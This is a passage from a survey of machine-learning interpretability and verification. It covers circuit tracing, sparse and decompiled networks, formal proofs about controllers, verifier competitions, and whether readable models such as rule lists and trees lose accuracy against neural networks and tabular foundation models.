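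Their introductory example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completes it with "Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the diagram also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

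Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these diagrams cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The method does not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. According to Anthropic, the tracing takes a few hours. People used to label and group the features by hand, but *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this.

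A diagram of this kind describes one prompt. Other methods look for a circuit, a small part of the network that handles a whole type of task, but the circuit may not work for other tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit does the task about as well as the whole network. One circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the task used to find it, but 0.04 on working out which person in a sentence receives something.

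### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to change how the network is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then deleted as many units as they could without making the model fail. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall prediction error.

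For example, a Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One unit in the model detects quotation marks of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. The model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is deleted, but it fails when only the circuit is deleted.

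Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they expect sparse models never to match the best ones. Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights and had an LLM write a short rule describing where in a text each one matters, though not what it does. They accepted a rule if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most a quarter. Of the nonzero weights they sampled, 15 per cent reliably passed this test in the OpenAI model, compared with 0.4 per cent in an ordinary language model.

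A less demanding method is to leave most of the network alone and make only its last steps readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts taken from a library of over 33,000. The concepts' contributions to each possible next word add up, so a person can see exactly how much each one counted. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But an ordinary network still determines which concepts are present, so, as with a neurosymbolic program, only the steps after that network are readable. Part of each prediction also bypasses the named concepts.

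### Turning a trained network into code

If a network has learned a simple procedure, it may be possible to recover that procedure as a program. Unlike distillation, this approach starts from what happens inside the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated it in *Opening the AI black box* for small networks that read a list one item at a time. Their system finds the smallest network that does the task perfectly and rewrites its weights in the simplest equivalent form. It then clusters the network's internal states, matches the clusters to whole numbers or bits (zeros and ones), and searches for the shortest formulas that describe how one state leads to the next.

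From a network that had learned to add binary numbers, it recovered the method children learn at school. With plain names, the program does this for each pair of digits x and y, starting from the right:

```
digit = carry xor x xor y
carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0
```

Here "xor" gives 1 if an odd number of the three values are 1. Somebody who knows binary arithmetic can see that the program works for numbers of any length.

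The step that simplifies the weights makes a large difference to the reader. For the sum of the last five numbers in a list, the system produced a program that stores those numbers and adds them. Without simplification, it produced this program, which updates all five variables at once for each new number x:

```
start: a = 198, b = -11, c = -3, d = 483, e = 0
a = -b + c + 190
b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
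c = b - e + 8
d = -b + e - x + 472
e = a + b - e - 187
output = 483 - d
```

The system solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve by writing code from examples. It failed when a network's internal states did not fall into neat clusters, as in the task of finding the most frequent number in a list.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The method first translates the network into an equivalent program, which can be very long, then deletes whatever has little effect on the answers and replaces tables of weights with named operations where possible. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a text, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count how often each character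 appears and pick the one with the highest count.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the short program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The method succeeded only for networks that also worked on inputs longer than those used in training. These included networks for 14 artificial languages, and the method succeeded on nine. They suggest that the other networks rely on a mixture of shortcuts and contain no short program. If a network that predicts deaths from pneumonia combines hundreds of weak clues, it may not contain a short program either.

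Researchers have extracted code for only individual parts of full-sized language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had an LLM write Python programs that imitate attention heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16 per cent on average. But the researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, and some of those did little. In one model, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone.

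An LLM can also write a readable network from scratch. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 set every weight without training. On 13 tasks with known solutions, such as sorting and multiplication, the networks answered every test question correctly, with a median of 166 weights. Claude then described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session that saw only the description and the task built another network that also scored 100 per cent. GPT-4 almost never succeeded in rebuilding the longer Karel programs from descriptions, but a model that already knows how to sort needs little help from a description. Where no known procedure exists, the networks were much larger and less accurate. For example, one that judges whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 hand-written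 word patterns.

### Doing a reader's four jobs with a network

A computer can work out the exact output of either a network or a program. A person can follow extracted code or the quotation-mark circuit by hand, much as they would follow a short program. Attribution scores and traced diagrams don't help a person work out an output, because they explain one that the network has already produced. With Steerling-8B, a person can check the final addition but cannot work out the concepts from the text.

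The best argument that a network's behaviour can be predicted is that testers can run the network on millions of inputs. If a million randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million cases of that kind will fail. This method works equally well for programs, including hard-to-read ones such as the packing rule c14.

Testing reveals much less about conditions the test left out, and here a short program can have an advantage. A reader who works out why c12 avoids certain gaps can predict trouble when small items arrive. Gao and colleagues made a similar prediction from a sparse network that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. Its circuit measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a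 long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. But each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers had chosen tasks that looked simple. Attribution scores and traced diagrams are less useful for this kind of prediction because each describes a single case.

Finding faults depends largely on whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. A doctor who suspects that a network treats asthma as protective can have someone switch asthma on and off in 10,000 patient records and check whether the predicted risk is lower with asthma than without it. This tests the network directly, and she does not need to understand its weights. But she has to think of asthma first, whereas she would see it if she read a short rule list. A computer could run the same test on each of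 40 inputs, but those inputs also form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three that might interact.

A network that reads text or images has no input called "asthma", so a person looking for faults has to study its internal values. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe these values in English and another to reconstruct them from the description. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original values. The researchers used the descriptions to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the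 questions into English but left the answers in Russian.

Few short programs could answer questions in any language, so there is no readable alternative to compare this with. The descriptions also contain false statements. One names a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. The Russian case was convincing because other people could look at the faulty data.

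People can change a model by editing its internal features as well as its weights. Swapping the Texas features for California ones worked, and Steerling-8B lets users strengthen or weaken a named concept. Researchers also changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" by editing the English description of the model's internal values and converting it back into values, but this worked only about half the time. An edit to a threshold in a short program always takes effect exactly as written, though its wider consequences may be just as hard to foresee.

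Since November 2026, LLMs have also edited weights directly. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes work by Takehi and colleagues at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing policy for a simulated car by changing 3.5 per cent of its weights. On *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, LLMs could write small control networks but were not yet precise enough to repair existing ones without causing other damage.

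Even if nobody understands a network, a hospital can help a patient contest a decision by running the network again with one fact changed. The hospital can then tell him, for example, that he would have received the treatment if his blood pressure had been below 150. Anyone with access to the network can check this. An attribution score is a poorer basis for an appeal because, as *AGOP-IxG* warns, it may sound plausible and still be inaccurate.

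A plausible description of what a network has learned can even come from something other than the network. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 each, and asked what they had learned. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photos, Claude correctly named the collection and found that the weights divide the outputs into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes as if they were in the usual order. It said that a network which classifies satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy was for animal photos. It also guessed CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence, for a network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled until the network did worse than chance.

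## Proving what a program or a network will do

Running a model on a million random cases can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none. Formal verification can rule them out by proving mathematically that a program or network has a stated property on every input in a stated range. Verma and colleagues count formal verification, alongside readability, among the main benefits of learning programs instead of networks.

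### A proof for each branch

Their accelerator program for the Aalborg track has two branches, one for driving near the centre line and one for everywhere else. Suppose somebody wants to know how large its output can get if the engine speed always stays between 0 and 1. Near the centre line the target is 0.44, so the gap between target and actual speed is never below −0.56 or above 0.44. Each of the three terms then has a smallest and a largest value:

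| Term | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.97 × current gap | −2.23 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 × sum of the last five gaps | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 48.79 × latest drop in speed | −48.79 | 48.79 |
| Total | −51.05 | 50.57 |

In the other branch the target is 0.40, and the same calculation gives −51.21 to 50.40. The program has only these two branches, so the output always lies between −51.21 and 50.57. The proof takes a few minutes by hand and covers infinitely many combinations of readings.

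Verma and colleagues used standard software to prove that the output stays between −54.53 and 53.03, a correct but slightly looser range. They admit that such bounds are of little use in their simulator because it clips every command to a fixed range.

They also proved that the program is smooth in a limited sense. If the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This too is easy to check by hand. Within a branch, the output changes by at most 52.77 (the sum of the three coefficients) times the change in engine speed, or less than 0.317. The program may also switch branches between the two steps, which adds 0.161 and brings the total to less than 0.478.

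This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it allows the output to change by 0.49. The program's whole output is only about 0.16 when the engine is running steadily just below its target. The guarantee also doesn't apply when engine speed rises by 0.01 in a single step, and quick changes like this make the output jump.

Paleja and colleagues describe a similar check for their ICCTs, the trees that end in small formulas. Their example is checking that a car never accelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared when a person is within five metres. Each question in the tree tests one input, so the cases that reach the end of a branch form a box, with lower and upper limits for every input. The software ignores branches that apply only at longer distances. For each remaining branch, it calculates the largest output, which is always at a corner of the box because the formula is a weighted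 sum. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of questions times the number of inputs. Paleja and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this but no timings.

### Cases that multiply

The same question is harder to answer for a neural network, even the twelve-weight network for CartPole. If both its inputs, the position sum s and the pole velocity v, stay between −3 and 3, then unit a outputs at most 5.3, unit b at most 5.7 and unit c at most 6.2, and none outputs less than zero. The final sum is a − 2b + 0.5c, so it cannot exceed 5.3 + 3.1 = 8.4.

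This quick calculation is enough to prove that the final sum never exceeds 9. It cannot prove that the sum never exceeds 7, although this is also true, because it does not account for the fact that unit a reaches its maximum when v is 3 and unit c when v is −3, so the two cannot happen together. To prove the lower limit, the verifier has to split the problem by which units are on, as Orfanos's translation into a tree does. Two of the eight cases cannot occur in this range, and checking the weighted sums for the other six gives a true maximum of 6.6.

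Each further unit can double the number of cases, so a good verifier calculates quick bounds first and splits on a unit only if they are too loose. It then repeats the process on each half. This works because many units stay on, or stay off, throughout a small range of inputs.

### Questions that are easy for trees

Computer scientists can prove that some questions about networks are, in general, hard for any software to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* for four questions about a model's decision, using models with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means that the time can grow extremely fast in the worst case with every known method, and most computer scientists believe no better method exists.

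| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Among all possible cases that share these facts, how many get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

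Suppose a patient is denied a treatment based on a decision tree, and he wants to know the fewest answers that would have to change for the result to be "treat." The hospital can count how many of his answers differ from those on each branch that ends in "treat," and take the lowest count. A tree with 1,024 branches needs at most 1,024 short counts. A network with 40 yes-or-no inputs has over a trillion possible input combinations, and no known shortcut works for every network.

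Finding the shortest complete reason for a decision is hard even for trees, although it may be the most natural thing to ask for. The patient wants to know why he was refused, and the branch that led to his refusal may include questions that made no difference.

These results hold for a tree and a network of similar size, but a tree that does the same job may have to be far larger. A question that is easy to answer for trees in theory is hard in practice when the tree is astronomically large, as in Orfanos's translation of a big network. The results also assume that each question in the tree tests one input. An oblique tree with a single question is a weighted sum, so counting the cases that get a yes is already hard for oblique trees. Barceló and colleagues studied whether common beliefs about interpretability match a formal measure, and on most of these questions the beliefs do match. They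 do not claim to have measured how well people understand a model.

### What network verifiers can do now

In 2018, Verma and colleagues wrote that they knew of no tool that could verify their driving network in a reasonable time. The network had three layers of 600 nodes, and Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, had handled only much smaller ones, such as some for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

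Those 300-unit aircraft networks are now a routine test in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 186 questions about them originally took from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

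| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifiers, seven layers of 250 units | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 | at most 2 minutes on average |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 | 100 seconds |
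| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 | at most 20 minutes on average |

Size alone therefore no longer prevents tools from verifying a network like the racing one. The seven-layer classifiers have about as many weights, and α,β-CROWN settled 153 of the 180 questions about them. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, as they did for some of these classifiers. The tools have probably improved since, because *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next round for July 2026.

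The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but their attention calculations are harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this test, had also removed the questions that a simple method could easily answer. The VGG-16 test included some very easy questions, such as whether changing one pixel can change the label.

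Most proofs about image networks cover only small changes to one known picture. Seventeen proofs about VGG-16, for example, cover only seventeen small sets of similar pictures. Researchers would rather prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show one. Properties are much easier to state when the inputs are named quantities, such as blood pressure or the distance to the next car. This advantage comes from the inputs, so a network that uses them has it too.

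Verification times for trees and networks can rarely be compared fairly. In the competition, all the tools were given the same questions and ran on computers of equal cost, yet on a set of networks for databases and video streaming, α,β-CROWN settled 194 questions and another tool settled 17. When one team verifies a tree and another verifies a network, the difference in time may come mostly from the tools, computers or properties they chose.

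### A property and a model of the surroundings

A proof about a controller does not by itself show that a car will avoid a crash. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, explains what is missing with an example of two cars. The front car keeps a constant speed, and a network controls the one behind. If the rear car is closing at a speed v and brakes at a rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5, that is 10 metres. A proof that the cars never collide has three parts:

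1. A verifier proves that the network brakes at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B).
2. A second proof shows that this remains true once the software has converted the sensor readings into the numbers the network uses, and converted the network's output back into a braking command.
3. A third proof uses the equations of motion to show that a car that brakes like this, and starts with a large enough gap, never reaches the car in front.

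Network verifiers handle only the first part. The third part depends on the assumption that the front car keeps its speed. Suppose the rear car is 12 metres behind, closing at 10 metres per second, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the front car keeps its speed, the gap stops shrinking with 2 metres to spare. But if the front car is braking at 3 metres per second squared, the proof, though still correct, no longer applies, and the cars collide after about 1.4 seconds.

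The property in the first part is also strange, because it requires hard braking even when the front car is a kilometre away, and a controller that only brakes would satisfy it. Komendantskaya chose it to keep the example simple, but developers could write a similarly flawed requirement without noticing. Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what people want (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*).

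The proofs quickly become narrower as the surroundings become more realistic. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard cruise-control problem in which the lead car suddenly slows down. The following car must keep a gap of 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The proof needs to cover only the next five seconds, initial speeds that vary by 0.2 metres per second, and a network with five layers of 20 units. One of the four competing tools analyses a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously when it actually acts only every tenth of a second.

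Proving how a learned program will behave in its surroundings requires a model of those surroundings, just as it does for a network. Neither of the properties that Verma and colleagues proved shows that their car stays on the track. To prove that, they would have needed equations for the car and the track as well as the program. VIPER, a method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, fits decision trees to a trained network because the trees are easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues applied it to tasks with simple equations, and proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps the CartPole pole stable.

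Developers can also leave the network unverified and use a small program, called a safety shield, to guard against unsafe actions. Renkhoff and colleagues describe some shields that check each action the network proposes and replace it if it is unsafe, and others that limit the network's choices beforehand. Engineers then need to verify only the shield, which may be short enough to read. But the shield needs a model of what is safe, and if its information about pedestrians comes from another network, it cannot protect a pedestrian that network has missed.

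### Checking the proof

A verifier is a large program and can be wrong. In the 2025 competition, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 questions about CIFAR-100 images, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of them, so the two tools' answers must conflict on at least 19 questions. The reason may be that one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results under two rules, and NNV came first on this benchmark under one and last under the other.

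Another benchmark consists of 50 false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find. Two tools wrongly reported proofs, one for 12 of the properties and the other for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different hardware, so a property can hold on one computer and fail on another. Rounding can affect a learned program in the same way when an input is very close to a threshold.

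One remedy is for the verifier to record its full proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. Komendantskaya describes how researchers did this for the verifier Marabou. Their first checker was ordinary C++ code, which could have had errors too. Another team therefore wrote a checker in Imandra, a system for proving things about programs, and proved that it works correctly.

This arrangement would also suit programs written by LLMs. The LLM can supply a proof along with the code, and nobody has to trust the LLM if a reliable checker accepts the proof. For example, nine lines of the Karel program TopOff never run because the robot always has a wall on its right and open floor on its left. That explanation is already most of a proof. The rest is showing that this stays true as the robot moves, which it does because the other instructions only move the robot forward or put down a marker.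 This proof, too, depends on the surroundings. If the grid had only one row, there would also be a wall on the left, and the second loop would run.

Ordinary code can be harder to verify than a network. A ReLU network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, but a program with loops may run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The restricted languages of the racing program and the ICCTs avoid this problem, but the Python that LLMs usually write has it unless someone limits the loops.

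A proof about a model can be valid even if nobody understands the model, as the 17 proofs about VGG-16 show, but somebody has to choose which property to check. With a suitable verifier, a hospital could find out whether asthma ever lowers the risk that a small network predicts, for every possible patient and not just the 10,000 in its records. Somebody would still have to think of checking asthma, as they would when testing the network on those records.

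## What is lost in performance

A model that people can read and verify may make more mistakes than a neural network. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and many researchers still assume this. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the assumption a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

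### Rudin's case

Rudin argues that short rule lists and simple formulas usually predict about as well as neural networks when the data is properly prepared. Her claim is mainly about tables with meaningful columns, such as age, blood pressure or the number of missed payments. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should not rely on a black box with a separate explanation, which may misdescribe the model. She suggests that the law could ban black boxes for certain decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker law would make sellers report how well readable models do on the same task.

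Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County, Florida, this learned rule list was about as accurate:

```
if age is 18 to 20 and sex is male:                   predict arrest within two years
else if age is 21 to 23 and there are 2 or 3 priors:  predict arrest
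else if there are more than 3 priors:                 predict arrest
else:                                                 predict no arrest
```

COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest no better than readable models.

A short model has practical advantages that a test on clean data does not measure. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three answers. People can also use a readable model to improve the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Power engineers could comment on the simpler models, which helped the team find errors in the data. Correcting these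 errors improved the predictions significantly.

### Many models that are nearly as good

Rudin argues that simple models succeed because a dataset often has many nearly optimal models, some of which are likely to be simple. These nearly optimal models form the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

An invented example shows why this depends on chance. A lender knows two yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and the four combinations are equally common. The table gives the share of applicants who default, first when chance plays a large part and then when the two facts determine who defaults.

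| Applicant | Default, with luck | Default, without luck |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment and has high debt | 80% | 100% |
| Missed a payment only | 55% | 100% |
| Has high debt only | 55% | 100% |
| Neither | 20% | 0% |

The best rule predicts default for anyone with missed payments or high debt. Because outcomes depend partly on luck, it is right for only 67.5 per cent of applicants. A simpler rule that asks only about missed payments is right for 65 per cent. The gap is small because the two rules differ only on applicants with high debt and no missed payments, who are only slightly more likely to default than not. In a test on 400 applicants, the simpler rule would do at least as well as the best one about one time in six. Of the 16 possible rules, four are within five percentage points of the best.

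When luck plays no part, the best rule is always right and the simpler one is right for only 75 per cent of applicants, so the Rashomon set contains only the best rule.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from real credit data with 23 inputs, supplied by the company FICO. An eight-layer neural network predicted 72.2 per cent of outcomes correctly, logistic regression 73.1 per cent, and a decision tree with seven endpoints about 72 per cent. These differences mean little, because the results varied by about two percentage points with the choice of test data. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and the organisers had not expected a readable model to be as accurate as a black box.

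*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the argument. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, meaning the two make similar predictions. Then the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as there are non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. The weak point is the assumption that a simple model is always close by. This is reasonable for short and long decision trees on noisy data but need not hold elsewhere.

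Researchers can now list every small tree in the Rashomon set using TreeFARMS, software introduced in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022). In tests reported in *Falling Trees* (2026), TreeFARMS found an average of 4,142 trees for data on re-arrests, where even good trees make many errors, and about five for a dataset on which good trees make few. We would expect this difference from the argument about luck.

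A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for accountability. In the lending example, a rule based only on debt is as accurate as the one based on missed payments, but the two rules give different decisions for half of all applicants. An applicant who is refused a loan under one rule can read it and reasonably ask why the lender did not use the other. Rudin and colleagues mostly see the choice as an advantage, because an expert can pick the model that fits what she knows. A doctor could reject every model that treats asthma as protective and still have accurate ones left.

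Rudin and colleagues also accept that the argument does not cover distillation. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no random noise, and a simpler program will generally imitate it less well than a more complex one.

### Networks that read tables

Studies disagree on whether interpretable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were slightly less accurate, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) argues that such findings are compatible. Requiring a simple model reduces accuracy if no simple model fits the pattern, but can improve it if there are too few data to fit a complex one.

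In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) goes further and writes that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". This is now too strong for tables in general, because tabular foundation models have improved quickly since 2025. Developers train these networks in advance, often on artificial tables. A trained network then takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the best predictors on standard benchmarks are now these networks rather than boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

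One such benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), now has 51 datasets. The table shows some of the October 2026 results that Cheng, Gao and colleagues reproduce in *TabAbax* (2026).

| Method | What there is to read | Elo rating | Average error reduction still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | A large network | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | A large network | 1,859 | 8% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Many small trees | 1,368 | 18% |
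| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Mainly one curve per input | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sums | 949 | 35% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 Elo points means ten expected wins for every loss. On that scale, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 39 datasets out of 40. Elo ratings don't reflect the margin of each win. The last column measures that margin by comparing each method's error with the lowest error on the same dataset. For example, AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk, and a perfect score is 1. If the explainable boosting machine scored 0.900, its error would be 0.100, and reducing that error by 21 per cent would raise its score to 0.921.

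This leaderboard's 99 entries include no single decision trees or rule lists, so it doesn't show how much performance the most readable models lose. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of tabular foundation models over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, while XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, averaged 0.828.

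The best method still varies from one dataset to another. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on heart disease, 0.901 to 0.885, but lost on two large collections of intensive-care records, 0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792. Both models are hard to read, so a hospital would have to include a readable model in its own comparison. Rudin and colleagues recommend first measuring how well a black box does, then trying to match it with a modern readable method.

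BeyondArena, another benchmark, tests how well models cope when conditions change, using data from later dates or from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3.5 did worse on these tests than tuned networks of an older type, though it caught up when they left out the largest tables. Among the 41 entries that Cheng and colleagues list, the only readable models are linear, and they rank near the bottom.

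Developers can also make part of a tabular network easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. On 55 datasets, this did about as well as existing tabular foundation models. A doctor could see which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to her own patient.

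Whether a small loss of accuracy is worth it depends on what people do with the readable model. If a rule list is right for 83 per cent of patients and a network for 86 per cent, the rule list makes 30 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. It is the better choice only if reading it helps people prevent more than 30. They might do this by finding a fault in the data, as in New York. They are less likely to do it by studying the rules during each decision. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who could see inside a model were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

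### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison for control tasks in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled existing networks for 16 tasks, including simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games, into about 40,000 small policies. These were linear formulas, ordinary and oblique decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and ReLU networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units.

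They measured readability without human participants. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands for the effort of working through a single decision, and the size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. These correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability. Standard software runs large and small policies at almost the same speed, so Kohler and colleagues first rewrote each policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time. One of their examples is for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With plain names, it reads:

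```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.63
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
choose whichever is largest
```

When the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the program pushes right unless the car is already rolling left faster than about 0.009. So it mostly pushes in the direction the car is moving. The program is short and fast, but a reader has to do some algebra to work out that it behaves this way.

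Trees were more readable than networks when measured by computing time, but networks were sometimes more readable when measured by program size, which counts every branch of a tree. No type of policy gave the best combination of score and readability on every task. A tree was best for Pong, where only fairly simple policies succeeded, perhaps because simplicity prevents overfitting. A small network was best for LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task. No policy reached the target score of 2,000 in Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs.

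The small policies failed at Seaquest even though they did not have to interpret an image. Other software had already turned the picture into information about the objects on the screen. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a policy takes to compute.

A readable program may still be able to play Seaquest. Kohler and colleagues made only about 400 policies for all four Atari games, limited their size, and obtained them by imitation, which is where Rudin and colleagues expect simplicity to reduce performance the most. Kohler and colleagues' two measures of readability are also rough. A computer compares two numbers about as easily as it multiplies them, whereas most people find comparing much easier. The 14-line Karel program TopOff would probably do well on both measures, yet most participants in Bashir and colleagues' study could not match it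 to its video. Kohler and colleagues checked that their measures agree with the general findings of earlier user studies, but did not test them on readers.

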